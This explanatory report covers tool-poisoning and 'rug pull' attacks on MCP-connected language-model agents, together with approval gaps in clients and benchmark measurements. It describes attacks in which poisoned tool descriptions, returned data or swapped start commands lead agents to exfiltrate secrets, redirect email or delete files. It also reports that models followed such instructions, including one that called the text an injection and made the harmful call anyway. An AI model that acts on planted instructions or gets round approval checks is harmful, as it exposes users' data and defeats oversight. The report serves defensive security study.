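# Third-party tools for language-model agents that change after approval: the risk, and what pinning, signing and re-review guarantee

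## What does a user approve when connecting a tool to an agent?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, chooses and carries out actions by calling tools. A tool is a function, such as one that sends an email or queries a database. People outside the company that builds an agent write many of its tools, and they can change a tool after a user, an employer or the keeper of a public catalogue has approved it for agents to use. Security researchers call such a change a rug pull if it is harmful. How well an approval protects against a rug pull depends on what exactly the person approved and what the agent's software records of it.

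Many agents find and call third-party tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that dates from late 2024. Before then developers wrote a separate connector for each pairing of model and data source, or built for one vendor's plugin system, as Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues recount in *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025). When the Model Context Protocol (2026) project released the current revision of its specification on July 28, it reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. (Download counts include automated systems that fetch the same package over and over, so they are a poor guide to the number of users.)

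In MCP, a server is a program that offers tools. A client is the application that runs the agent, connects to servers and asks the user for approval. MCP's documents divide the client into a "host" application and a connector inside it, but this distinction doesn't affect approval.

### One connection, step by step

Suppose a user wants an agent to look up the weather. The client first has to start or contact a server. It launches a local server as a subprocess on the user's machine and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output. A remote server runs on the provider's machines, and the client reaches it over HTTP. The two sides used to open a connection with a handshake and then maintain a session (Park, 2026, *Introducing MCP 7-28 for AI Application Developers*). The protocol's July revision removed both, according to *Key Changes* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), and every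 request now includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities.

Next the client requests the tool list. The server returns a tool definition for each tool, containing a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for the input. Some definitions also include a display title, icons, an output format or annotations about the tool's behaviour. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives the example of a tool named get_weather, which has the description "Get current weather information for a location" and takes one argument, the location.

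What the user sees when connecting a tool varies widely. When a user adds a local server with one click, Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires the client to show a dialog before connecting, with the exact command it will run, including every argument. The server has not yet started or sent any tool definitions, so the user approves a command without having seen the tools. With a remote server, the user often sees a sign-in page instead, which asks for access to an account.

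The client then places the tool definitions in the model's context, the text that the model reads before it produces each reply. StackOne, which sells tool integrations, reports that GitHub's server has 94 tools, whose definitions total about 17,600 tokens (word fragments). Few people would read that much before approving the connection.

Finally the model picks a tool and writes the arguments. The client may ask the user to confirm, then forwards the call. The server runs the function and sends back a result, which the client also adds to the model's context. MCP's designers meant tools to be "model-controlled", so the model can repeat this step many times for one user request.

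### Where tools come from, and whose credentials they hold

A local server usually comes as a package, a bundle of code that a package manager downloads from a registry. A registry is a public catalogue of servers, packages or extensions. The main registries for JavaScript and Python, npm and PyPI, existed long before agents, and the MCP project runs its own registry for servers. Most packages need other packages, called dependencies, to run.

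Agents also gain abilities through means other than MCP. Code editors accept extensions, which are marketplace add-ons that run inside the editor and can include tools. Agent skills are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent reads and follows when a task calls for them. The overview of the Model Context Protocol specification lists an optional extension for delivering skills through servers. However a tool is delivered, its author can usually change several parts of it separately, such as the wording of its definition or the code on a remote machine.

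A tool that reads a mailbox needs access to it, so the user commonly provides credentials when approving the tool. Local servers tend to get theirs from environment variables, which are settings that the operating system passes to a program at launch. Remote servers that require authorization receive an access token with each request, as Park explains. A local server also runs with the same privileges as the client unless someone confines it, so it can typically read the user's files. None of this access lapses when the tool changes. A mail tool that received a token in March still has it in June, even if its author changed the code in April, unless the token expires or someone revokes it.

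### Why a tool definition is also an instruction

A language model reads a tool's description in the same stream of text as the user's request and acts on it. For a human programmer, a function's description is documentation, which can mislead but does nothing by itself. In *Why MCP security is different*, the security consultant Schneider compares tool descriptions to code that executes inside the model's reasoning. The comparison is loose, since a model may ignore a sentence while a processor would never skip an instruction, but it correctly implies that anyone who can edit the description can influence the agent.

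Models follow instructions they find in content, and cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from somebody else's. Prompt injection exploits this weakness. An attacker puts instructions into text that the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model carries them out as though the user had asked. In a March 2026 post, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) cite a demonstration in which the instructions were in the description of a calendar event. An MCP server fetched the event, and a second tool could do damage because it was able to run code on the user's machine.

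Tool poisoning is prompt injection through a tool's definition. The name comes from Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), which listed Anthropic, OpenAI, the automation service Zapier and the code editor Cursor among those exposed. For example, a weather tool's ordinary description might be followed by a sentence telling the model to copy private data into the location field. A poisoned definition reaches the model as soon as the client loads the tool list, whereas text planted in a web page reaches it only when an agent visits the page. The definition can also affect how the model uses other tools, even if the model never calls the poisoned one.

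A tool is hard to judge in isolation because its risk depends on what else the agent can do. The programmer Simon Willison uses the phrase "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. An attacker who controls one piece of the content such an agent reads can get data out. The Model Context Protocol maintainers conclude that the risk belongs to the whole session, because users routinely combine tools from several servers. A user who approves a calendar server on Monday and a code-running server on Tuesday has accepted the combination, though no approval dialog showed the two together.

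### What an approval attaches to

To honour an approval later, a client records an identifier for what the user approved and checks for it the next time. The choice of identifier determines which later changes go unnoticed.

| Identifier on record | Changes that pass unnoticed | Changes that prompt a new decision |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the tool or server | New definition, new code or a new owner under the old name | A different name |
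| File path or start command | New contents at the path; a newer package that the same command fetches | An edited path or command |
| Version number | New contents under the old number, where the registry allows that; newer dependencies | A new version number |
| Publisher's key | Anything the key's holder signs, including a harmful release | A release with no signature, or another key's |
| Digest (a short fingerprint of exact bytes) | Anything outside those bytes, such as a remote service that the code contacts | Any change to the bytes |

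Names are the weakest choice in the table. Model Context Protocol rules ask only that tool names be unique within one server, and warn that two servers may share a name. The obligation to show a start command in full stops an attacker from hiding a second command off the edge of the dialog. But if the command names a package without a version, the package manager decides which version to run, so a user who reads the whole command still can't tell what code it will fetch next month.

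At the other extreme is a digest, and the changes it detects depend on which bytes the client hashes. If the author of the weather tool rewrites its description, a digest of the tool's definition changes, but a digest of the server's package stays the same if the server downloads its descriptions from the author's website when it starts.

According to the Model Context Protocol maintainers, most clients treat installation itself as the sign of trust and draw no finer distinctions. The maintainers know the field, but they give no count to support this broad claim. If they are right, users usually approve little more than an entry in a list of installed servers.

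The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has much stricter guidance on OAuth consent than on tool approval. Some MCP servers act as go-betweens for another company's service and sign the user in through OAuth, the standard behind "allow this app to access your account" pages. Such a server must tie the user's consent to one specific client identifier. It must also check that the address that will receive the authorization code exactly matches the registered one, and reject the request if the address has changed without a new registration. But a server can replace a tool definition that the user has read, and no MCP rule requires the client to treat the earlier consent as void.

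Security engineers call this kind of gap a "time of check to time of use" problem. A program verifies something, the thing changes, and the program then acts on the earlier result. The same guidance gives an example in which a client looks up an internet domain and finds that it points to a harmless address, but before the client sends its request, an attacker points the domain at a machine inside the company's network. The guidance suggests that the client keep the address it checked and use that one for the request. The gap in this example lasts moments, but the gap between approving a tool and using it can last months, and the agent may call the tool hundreds of times after a single approval.

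Confirming every call shortens the time between approval and use, but does not eliminate the risk of an unnoticed change. A confirmation prompt typically shows the tool's name and the arguments the model has chosen, so the user checks the inputs. The tool's code, and the description that led the model to choose those arguments, may both have changed since the last prompt.

### What MCP requires, and what it leaves to the client

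In the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD a recommendation and MAY an option, but only when the words are in capitals. The specification's overview says clients "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", with a lower-case "must", and acknowledges that the protocol cannot enforce its security principles. The page about tools says there SHOULD always be a human who can refuse a call. A client that never asks therefore goes against a recommendation but breaks no formal requirement. Yet Gaire and colleagues describe human approval as the primary defence against agents' risky actions, and often the only one. When the US National Security Agency reviewed MCP in May 2026, it listed poor approval workflows among the weaknesses, according to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*.

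Annotations are a partial exception because the rule for them is a MUST. A server can label a tool read-only or destructive, and clients must treat these labels as untrusted unless they trust the server. A client that trusts the server may skip confirmation for read-only tools. If one of those tools later starts deleting files but keeps its read-only label, the client will still skip confirmation.

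A server must return a list of the tools currently available, which may change over time. Since July, servers have not been allowed to vary the list between connections, but they may still vary it with the caller's authorization. A reviewer with a test account can therefore see different tools from an employee with wider permissions.

Change notices are voluntary for both clients and servers. A client has to open a subscription and request that type of message, because Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* forbids servers to send any type the client has not requested. A server that has declared support for these notices then SHOULD send one when its tool list changes. The notice does not identify what changed, so the client has to fetch the list again and work out the difference. This works when an honest developer adds a feature, but an attacker can change a tool without sending a notice.

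What happens after a server sends notice that its tools have changed depends on the client. In the code editor Zed, users used to have to restart the server to load the new tools. *Add support for MCP tools/list_changed notification*, by Sørnes and Zubiaga, made Zed reload them automatically. This is convenient, but it also means that a new definition can reach the model in the middle of a session.

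The July revision added rules on caching, which govern how long a client may reuse a list it has fetched. Each list now comes with a lifetime in milliseconds; the example in Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) is 300,000, or five minutes. The lifetime is a hint, and the server may change its tools before that time is up. Once the lifetime expires, the client SHOULD fetch the list again when it next needs it, but may use the old copy if the fetch fails. Long lists arrive in pages, which are not guaranteed to date from the same moment.

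The client caches the tool list to save network traffic and discards it on schedule, so the cache is not a lasting record of what the user approved. The caching rules don't require the client to compare the new list with the old one or ask the user again. Servers SHOULD now return unchanged tools in the same order each time, so a client that compares digests of the whole list is less likely to raise a false alarm.

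Little has changed since July. In late November 2026, the draft of the next Model Context Protocol (MCP) revision listed two small changes, neither of them about approval or altered tools. The charter of MCP's Security Interest Group, which handles the project's security topics first, does cover "runtime drift and post-admission change", meaning changes to a tool, its schema or its behaviour after somebody has approved the server. The group is meant to consider "whether such changes are versioning, re-approval, or security events". It cannot write the answer into the protocol itself, because its job is to vet proposals and pass them to the responsible working group.

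## In what ways can an approved tool change?

A tool has six layers that somebody can alter separately, and "post-admission change" can mean a change to any of them. The layers are the tool definition that the server sends, the local configuration that determines what runs, the package code, its dependencies, the remote service the tool contacts, and the data the tool returns.

Suppose a small firm approves a tool called send_invoice in March. Its server is an npm package that runs on the bookkeeper's computer. The model supplies a customer's email address and an invoice number. The package turns the invoice into a PDF, using a library that somebody else wrote, and passes it to a delivery service that the tool's publisher runs on the internet. The service emails the PDF and returns a receipt, together with any automatic reply from the customer's mailbox. The client logs every call with its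 arguments and result. MCP recommends such a log but, as *ChainWatch* (2026) points out, does not require one.

### The tool definition

A server can send different tool definitions each time a client fetches them. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) demonstrates this with a directory-listing tool. The server's first tool list contained a harmless description, but its second list in the same session contained an altered one, and no protocol message signalled the change. MCP's rules now forbid a server to vary its list as a side effect of other requests, but a client cannot reliably tell such a change from a permitted one.

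The public MCP registry can't show whether a tool's definition has changed, because its format has no place for tool definitions. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected all 72,606 version records the registry held in August and found no tool definitions in any of them.

Suppose that in June the publisher adds a sentence to the description of send_invoice, claiming that every invoice must also go to an "audit" address. The model reads the sentence when it next receives the tool list, and adds the address to the recipients. If the client asks for confirmation and displays the arguments in full, the bookkeeper sees a familiar tool with an extra recipient. The log also shows the extra recipient, but it doesn't include the sentence that explains it unless the client stores tool definitions too.

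An altered description is harder to trace when it gives instructions about another provider's tool, because the session log can consist entirely of calls to that other tool. Invariant Labs connected the editor Cursor to a trusted email server and to a malicious server with a bogus tool for adding numbers. The bogus tool's description led the agent to send all email to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient.

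Other fields of a definition matter too. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, includes attacks through the descriptions of individual inputs, which the model also reads. One field has an effect without the model's involvement. If a remote server adds a property called x-mcp-header to an input, the client copies that input's value into an HTTP header, where intermediaries on the network can read it. Model Context Protocol advises servers not to mark passwords or personal data with this property. If the invoice mailer ran remotely and its publisher added the property to the customer's address, the model would write the same arguments as before, but more parties could read the address.

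### The local configuration

A client's configuration typically lists a label for each server and either a start command or an internet address. According to *MCP-DPT* (2026), many clients follow a "configure once, run always" model and relaunch every listed server at startup without asking again. Anyone who can edit the configuration can therefore change what runs at the next startup.

Any program running under the user's account, including another MCP server, may be able to edit the configuration file. *MCP-DPT* describes a malicious server that writes its own start command into the file so that it runs at every boot. A colleague may also be able to edit the file if a team shares it along with its source code, as in the MCPoison flaw in Cursor.

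Suppose the bookkeeper's settings entry for the invoice mailer now starts a lookalike package. The lookalike can send the original definition word for word, so the model receives the same text as before, and the log shows the usual tool name. To find the difference, the bookkeeper would have to open the settings. Inspecting the publisher's package wouldn't reveal it, because that package hasn't changed.

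### The package code and its dependencies

If the command that starts a tool doesn't specify a version, it may fetch the publisher's new release at the next launch. A new release of the invoice mailer could send a blind copy of every invoice to an outside address, as the npm package postmark-mcp did with its users' email in 2025. The model would send the same arguments and get back the same receipt as before. The log would contain only those, because it records only what passes between client and server. The delivery service's records might show the second recipient, but the firm may have no way to read them.

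Checking the tool's definition doesn't reveal this kind of change, because the definition stays the same. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing the tool's behaviour instead, by sending it test calls and comparing its answers with those recorded when it was trusted. The paper acknowledges that a tool would pass if it gave the same answers while copying data elsewhere.

An approved tool can also revert to older code. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists an attack in which a server goes back to a version with known flaws after reviewers have checked a later one. Both versions can be the publisher's genuine work, so a check of authorship alone would accept either.

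The PDF library that the mailer uses may change even if the mailer's package stays the same. Packages often accept a range of versions of a dependency, and the package manager picks one at installation, so two computers that install the same release of the mailer a month apart can run different code. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) notes that MCP servers often rely on libraries that volunteers maintain, and that a compromised library can introduce a backdoor into a server.

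If the PDF library began uploading a copy of each invoice, the bookkeeper and the model would again see nothing unusual, and the log would show nothing unusual either. Even the mailer's publisher might not know, because it hadn't released an update. The clue would be the library's new version number in the list of installed packages, if anyone had kept the old list to compare it with.

### The remote service

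The publisher can replace the delivery service's code at any time, without publishing a release or changing anything on the bookkeeper's computer. If the service starts putting a different bank account number in the PDFs, the model still receives a normal receipt, and the log stores that receipt. The customer sees the wrong account number, so the firm may first hear of the problem from a customer who has already paid.

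With a fully remote MCP server, the package code and its dependencies are also on the provider's machines. The client receives only tool definitions and results, so it has no direct way to check whether anything else has changed.

A server can also respond to a call by asking the user for more information, such as a GitHub username in Model Context Protocol's example. A tool definition has no field that lists the questions a tool may ask. A delivery service that had returned only receipts since March could start asking for the firm's bank login, in a client window the bookkeeper trusts. The bookkeeper would at least see the request, but might not realise that the tool's behaviour had changed.

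Someone else can take control of the tool's address. In one scenario that Shen and colleagues describe, a trusted server's domain registration expires and an attacker buys the domain, after which every client connects to the attacker's machines. The attacker can get a valid certificate for the domain, so the encrypted connection produces no warning. Clients that attach an access token to each request send it to the attacker with their first call.

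Sometimes a tool's address changes while its name stays the same, for example when a publisher edits a registry entry to point to a different host. Kraishan thinks most such moves are probably routine migrations, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

### The data that a faithful tool returns

A tool can cause harm even if its definition, configuration, code, dependencies and service are all as the firm approved them. The invoice mailer, for example, is designed to pass automatic replies to the model, so someone posing as a customer can put instructions for the model in a reply.

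The bookkeeper sees that the invoice went out, but the model also reads the instructions returned with the receipt and may follow them using any other tool it has. MCP lets a server declare a format for its results and recommends that clients check results against it, but instructions in a text field still fit the format and pass the check. The log is more useful here than for the other layers because it contains the hostile text and the calls that followed.

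The ContextCrush flaw exposed users of Context7 to this kind of attack. Context7 is an MCP server from Upstash that gives coding agents up-to-date documentation for software libraries. It had more than 8 million npm downloads when Infosecurity Magazine reported on the flaw. Anyone with a GitHub account could register a library on Context7 and add "custom rules" meant to help AI assistants interpret the documentation. Context7 passed these rules to agents exactly as submitted.

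Researchers at Noma Labs tested what a malicious entry could do. In their test, the agent searched for files containing credentials, sent their contents to a repository the attacker controlled, and then deleted local files under the pretext of tidying up. An attacker needed no access to Upstash's accounts or the victim's machine, and only had to wait for a developer's agent to look up the library.

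Upstash deployed a fix five days after the disclosure on February 18, 2026. The fix cleans the rules before agents receive them. Infosecurity Magazine called the flaw critical but reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it. *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists a score of 6.4 out of 10, or medium, assigned by the security company VulnCheck. Within that score, VulnCheck rated the damage to Context7 itself as none and the damage to the systems connected to it as high, which fits the case well.

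### Dormant triggers

A tool can also start to behave differently when no layer has changed. Its code may act harmfully only once a condition is met, such as a certain date, number of calls or input. Suppose the invoice mailer that the firm approved in March already contained code that, starting on October 1, would replace the bank account on large invoices. To the bookkeeper, the tool would seem to change overnight after working all summer, but the package's digest would still match the one from March because its bytes have not changed.

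Researchers have built such tools for experiments. *MCPShield* (2026) uses a weather server that works normally at first, then switches to malicious tools at a random point between the fifth and fifteenth call. *MCPShield* classes this as a rug pull, which is reasonable from the view of a remote server's user, who couldn't tell the switch from an update. In a local package, however, a reviewer could have found the switch in the code. *SkillTrojan* (2026) applies the idea to agent skills. The altered skill does its job on ordinary requests, but when a request meets the attacker's condition, the skill also runs hidden code while still giving a correct answer.

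A tool's definition can also contain a trigger. Shen and colleagues cite a demonstration by the security company Trail of Bits in which a tool description made the model send off the conversation history once the user wrote "thank you". Anyone who read the whole description at approval could have spotted the trigger.

Test calls reveal a trigger only if they set it off. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, two altered tools differed from the originals only on inputs outside the prepared set of test calls, so the check accepted both every time, however many of those calls it used.

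### Who makes the change

The same alteration to the invoice mailer can come from people in very different positions, and their position determines which layers they can reach.

| Who causes the change | Layers within reach | What still looks right |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher who planned it | Definition, package code, choice of dependencies, remote service | The account, signing key and address are all genuine |
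| Thief with publishing credentials | Package code, its list of dependencies, and any definition that ships with the package; the service only if the credentials also open the hosting account | The release comes from the usual account |
| Buyer of the project | Everything the publisher could change | The name and the release history |
| Buyer of an expired domain | Remote service, and any definition that the server downloads from that domain | The address and the package |
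| Compromised dependency | Dependencies, and then whatever the running code can reach, including the local configuration | The mailer's own package |
| Honest maintainer | The same layers as a planning publisher | Everything, including the maintainer's intentions |

People not listed in the table can also affect two of the layers. Anyone with access to the bookkeeper's files can edit the configuration, and anyone who can write something the tool reads can influence the data it returns.

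Honest maintainers change tools for good reasons. In *MCP*, a thread on Cursor's user forum, one contributor describes servers that offer only a login tool until the user signs in, and others that add tools to suit the current project. But a well-meant change can do the same harm as a malicious one. If the invoice mailer's maintainer added crash reports that happened to include customers' addresses, that data would leave the firm.

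The term "rug pull" suggests a planned betrayal. *From Viral to Void* (2026), a study of cryptocurrency fraud, explains that it comes from the idiom "pull the rug out from under someone". In a cryptocurrency rug pull, a project's founders attract investors and then disappear with the money. In one variant, which is close to what happens when a tool changes after approval, the founders keep the token but secretly replace the program behind it with a malicious version.

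In April 2025, Invariant Labs applied the term "rug pull" to an MCP server that changes a tool's description after the user has approved it. Willison (2025) relayed a similar account, in which a tool looks safe on the first day but by the seventh is diverting the user's API keys (the passwords that programs use).

Later usage of "rug pull" is broader. Shen and colleagues' catalogue lists under that term a swapped description, a redirected address, a backdoor in the code, a compromised dependency, and gradual drift, in which small changes that each look harmless together make the tool malicious. In one of the entry's scenarios, a calculator passes review, and six months later its maintainer loses control of the account. The entry does not mention edits to the local configuration, and the catalogue treats hostile returned data under separate headings. Shen and colleagues included a threat if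 someone had carried it out in a laboratory or in production, so the entry alone doesn't show that criminals use the technique.

### What a comparison can reveal

A check that compares a tool with a record made at approval can detect changes only in the layers that the record covers. If the firm keeps only a digest of the definition of send_invoice, it will detect the added sentence about the audit address but miss the blind copy in the new release, which a digest of the package would reveal. Neither digest covers a new version of the PDF library that the package manager fetches separately, and no digest of files on the bookkeeper's computer covers the delivery service.

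A change in one layer can affect another. If the new code behind the delivery service also words its receipts differently, comparing receipts will reveal a change in the returned data, but somebody still has to work out the cause. If the programmer had kept the old wording, the receipts would have matched and the comparison would have missed the new code.

The rule also needs an approved state to compare with. Most returned data has none because it is supposed to change, as when a mail tool returns new customer replies each day. A tool with a dormant trigger does have an approved state, but the comparison finds no change because the trigger was already there at approval.

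Even when a comparison finds a difference, it can't show whether the difference is harmful. Correcting a spelling mistake in the description of send_invoice and adding the sentence about the audit address both change the digest, so somebody has to read the new text to tell them apart.

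## Do clients and models notice when a tool changes?

The agent-building libraries that researchers have examined don't compare new tool definitions with old ones, and several popular clients have run changed start commands without asking the user again. The model may still catch a harmful change, because it receives every definition the client passes on. Some recent models resist nearly all the poisoned definitions in published tests, but a model doesn't normally see a tool's code.

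### A new command under an approved name

Projects in Cursor can include their own MCP configuration file, and Cursor used to ask the user to approve each entry in it once. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), of the security company Check Point, reported in *CVE-2025-54136* that Cursor tied this approval to the entry's name and never checked the command again. They called the flaw MCPoison.

In one demonstration, an attacker added an entry with a harmless command to a shared code repository, waited for a colleague to approve it, and then replaced the command but kept the entry's name. Cursor ran the new command without a prompt when the colleague next synchronised the repository or reopened the project, and again each time the project was opened. Cursor's advisory, quoted in The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025), called the result "remote and persistent code execution".

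The attacker needs permission to write to the repository or to the victim's files, so the public record of the flaw, MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), lists high privileges as a condition and gives a severity of 7.2 out of 10. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw in August 2025.

Check Point told Cursor about the problem on July 16, 2025, and Cursor released a fixed version on July 29. The release notes didn't mention the flaw, but Charikov and colleagues tested the new version and found that any edit to an entry, even one added space, triggered a new approval prompt. This safeguard covers only the configuration layer.

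### Trusting a folder and everything later put in it

Other vendors have decided against such a prompt. The security company Mindgard examined the coding agents Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex CLI (OpenAI) and Gemini CLI (Google). According to its *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, each agent asked whether the user trusted a project folder, then later ran changed start commands from that folder without asking again. Mindgard reported this to the three companies in February 2026, and all three closed the reports without treating the behaviour as a vulnerability.

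Claude Code prompts users to trust a folder and, according to Anthropic's documentation, separately prompts them to approve the MCP servers listed in a project's configuration. Belt's *MCP Config Swap* found that version 2.1.63 stored only the server's name after a user approved it. The approval prompt had shown the command and its arguments, but Claude Code didn't check either at later launches. Anthropic's documentation now refers to versions above 2.1.300, so the behaviour may have changed since Belt's test.

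Anthropic argued that a user who trusts a project also trusts its future contents, and relies on code review to keep them safe. OpenAI's reviewer worried that people who see too many prompts stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue, and pointed out that several developer tools might each ask about the same edit. Mindgard replied that the trust dialog doesn't mention future commits or people who join the project later. A reviewer can also easily miss one changed word in edits to forty files.

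The disagreement depends largely on how often these files change. Mindgard argues that they stay the same for months, so prompts would be rare, but it offers no measurements. Cursor's fix at least shows that one vendor found the extra prompts acceptable.

Mindgard also cited Microsoft's editor VS Code as a good example, quoting documentation that said users had to confirm their trust after a server's configuration changed. VS Code's current guidance is looser for servers defined in a project's own files, which can start without a separate prompt once the user trusts the project. Microsoft asks users to review the files themselves, "including changes made by others".

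### New definitions from a running server

Changed tool definitions get less attention than the start commands in these disputes. Shen and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that MCP clients do not alert users when a tool's definition changes. When a server sends notice that its tools have changed, Claude Code fetches the new list. Anthropic presents this as a convenience because the user doesn't have to reconnect. If the fetch fails, Claude Code keeps the old tools until a later attempt succeeds.

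GitLab's coding assistant has a stricter default, requiring the user to approve every MCP tool again in each session. But the user can turn on a setting that approves "all current and future tools" from a server, so tools added later need no further approval.

The tool list on screen isn't a reliable check either. In *MCP Server doesn't update*, a thread on Cursor's user forum, one poster explains that the editor's reload button restarts a server, but the editor may still show the old tools and descriptions. The poster recommends quitting and reopening the editor.

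Clients can differ this much because MCP doesn't require them to ask for approval again. Mohammadreza Rashidi's *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* reports eight tests in which a purpose-built client connected to a deliberately malicious server. The tests put hostile text in different places, including tool descriptions, input schemas and an error message. All eight texts reached the material that a client would pass to a model, and MCP never forced a new approval. Rashidi repeated the tests with three Python server libraries and got the same outcomes.

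"None of eight" is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only one of the eight tests, the one with the directory-listing tool, changed a tool after approval. Two of the three libraries come from the same official software kit, and the tests included no commercial client or language model. Still, the result is what one would expect from the specification. The altered description was in plain text, so a user could have noticed the new instruction if the client had displayed the description.

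Many developers build agents on a framework, a library that handles the exchange between a model and its tools. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, read the code of eleven frameworks and found none that compares a tool's description with an earlier one. All of them request the tool list at most once per session. A definition that changes after that request therefore has no effect until the next session, when the framework passes it to the model without flagging the change.

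Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all of them. LangChain, whose framework has the most downloads in the study, answered that its library is supposed to pass on information exactly as it arrives. Microsoft replied to a report about its AutoGen framework that an attacker would already have to control the server, and that AutoGen's documentation describes servers as trusted. That is a fair answer for servers that nobody should have connected, but not for a rug pull, which begins with a server that the user had good reason to trust. The maintainers of MCP's software kit replied that the protection against rug pulls is "host-side review of tool calls", meaning that the client should let a person check what the agent is about to do.

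### Does a person review the call?

In many clients, nobody notices when a tool changes unless the user or developer has changed the settings. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced the default behavior of 41 popular open-source products that connect to MCP servers: 25 finished applications and 16 software kits for building agents. Seven products, including VS Code, Gemini CLI and Zed, ask the user before ordinary tool calls. Codex CLI decides from the tool's annotations, and Qwen Code leaves the decision to another language model. The remaining 32 have no approval step by default, including all 16 software kits and well-known applications such as Cline, Goose and n8n.

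Yao and colleagues also examined a sample of 1,000 server code repositories from the official MCP registry. They counted a tool as destructive if it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. They estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step of their own (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%). Of 168 tools that do ask the user through the client by default, 130 can still run when the client cannot pass the question on.

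The researchers then paired 269 destructive tools with each client and determined whether a person would have to make a decision before the tool was called. They also calculated what would happen if clients behaved differently. The results for the 25 applications follow.

| What clients do | Destructive tools: pairs with no enforced human approval | Tools flagged as risky but judged harmless: pairs in which the user gets a prompt |
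|---|---|---|
| Current defaults | 60.7% | 32.5% |
| All pass on servers' questions | 56.7% | 35.2% |
| All ask unless a tool's label marks it as read-only or non-destructive | 5.4% | 82.6% |

The 60.7% figure depends heavily on which applications are counted. It fell to 47.5% when Yao and colleagues added seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code, Claude Desktop and Cursor, though they assessed these seven from documentation instead of code. For the 41 open-source products, including software kits, it was 74.9%. The percentages give every product equal weight, so they don't show what share of actual users or calls goes without approval.

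Yao and colleagues tested whether models would make harmful calls if nobody stopped them. They asked agents to delete one note from a list that also contained a planted instruction to delete a second note. Four of five inexpensive models together carried out the planted deletion in 479 of 960 runs. The fifth, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, never did so in 240 runs. Some versions of the tool required a confirmation setting before deleting anything, but the models could turn on that setting themselves and often did.

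All this assumes an honest server whose tools stay the same, so the study measures how often a safeguard exists but gives little evidence of how well it would work against a rug pull. The most effective change in the table relies on the server's own labels, which a malicious server could falsify.

Even a client that always asks for approval may not give the user enough information to decide. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, tried four kinds of tool poisoning on seven clients. Five didn't check the text of tool definitions. Claude Desktop and Cline showed the arguments of each call, but the user had to scroll sideways to read long ones, so stolen data could be out of view. Reviewing calls also doesn't stop an attack like MCPoison, in which the harmful command runs when the client starts the server,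 before the agent has called any tool.

### Models that read a poisoned definition

If the client passes an altered definition to the model without flagging the change, the outcome depends on how the model responds. Research on this question began with Invariant Labs' demonstrations in April 2025, in which agents in Claude Desktop and Cursor sent out private data. According to *MCP-ITP* (2026), Beurer-Kellner and Fischer, who wrote up the demonstrations, were the first to show how serious such attacks could be in MCP. The demonstrations proved that the attacks were possible but did not measure how often they worked.

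Later in 2025, a benchmark called MCPTox supplied the first large set of measurements. It added malicious definitions to 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools and tested 20 models. Huang and colleagues report that the attacks worked best on OpenAI's o1-mini, with a success rate of 72.8%. Every model refused less than 3% of the time. More capable models were often easier to exploit, according to *Weighing the Envelope* (2026), plausibly because they were better at following instructions of any kind.

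These results are now mainly of historical interest. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli tested 18 models in a more realistic setting. Each agent had an ordinary task, access to a file containing a planted secret, a legitimate server with five working tools, and a malicious server with poisoned text. They combined the models with 45 attack scenarios and 12 setups (the eleven frameworks and a direct connection to OpenAI's API), which gave 9,720 combinations.

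An attack counted as successful if the agent made a call that contained the secret or was aimed at the attacker's address, if the agent read a planted file that the attack asked for, or if the attacker's address received a request. By this definition, 22.9% of attacks succeeded. The secret is known to have reached the attacker's address in only 12.1% of those successes, partly because many calls went to imitation tools that recorded the attempt and sent nothing. The success rate therefore measures how often agents went along with an attack, which happened more often than data loss.

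Attack success rates varied widely between models: 0.4% against Claude Fable 5, 1.5% against Claude Opus 4.8, 12.4% against GPT-5.5, 44.1% against Llama 4 Maverick and 49.7% against Amazon's Nova Pro. The test included no Gemini model. Opus 4.8 explicitly refused and cited the poisoned description in 223 of 530 runs. This differs greatly from the refusal rates in MCPTox, but the two tests used different attacks.

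Recognising an attack doesn't always prevent it. Claude Sonnet 5 failed in only ten runs, but in four of them it described the text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway. A warning in the agent's output therefore doesn't prove that the agent stopped.

Newer models aren't always safer. Anthropic's recent models did much better than its previous ones, but attacks succeeded about twice as often against Mistral Large 3 as against Mistral Large 2. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) has similarly mixed results for tools that web pages offer to an agent in the browser. It compares two older models with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on five attacks that work through a tool's wording. The average success rate was lower on the newer models for three attacks, in one case falling from 35% to 17%. For a fourth, the average stayed at 36%, because the attack never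 worked on Claude but worked 72% of the time on Gemini. The fifth failed against every model.

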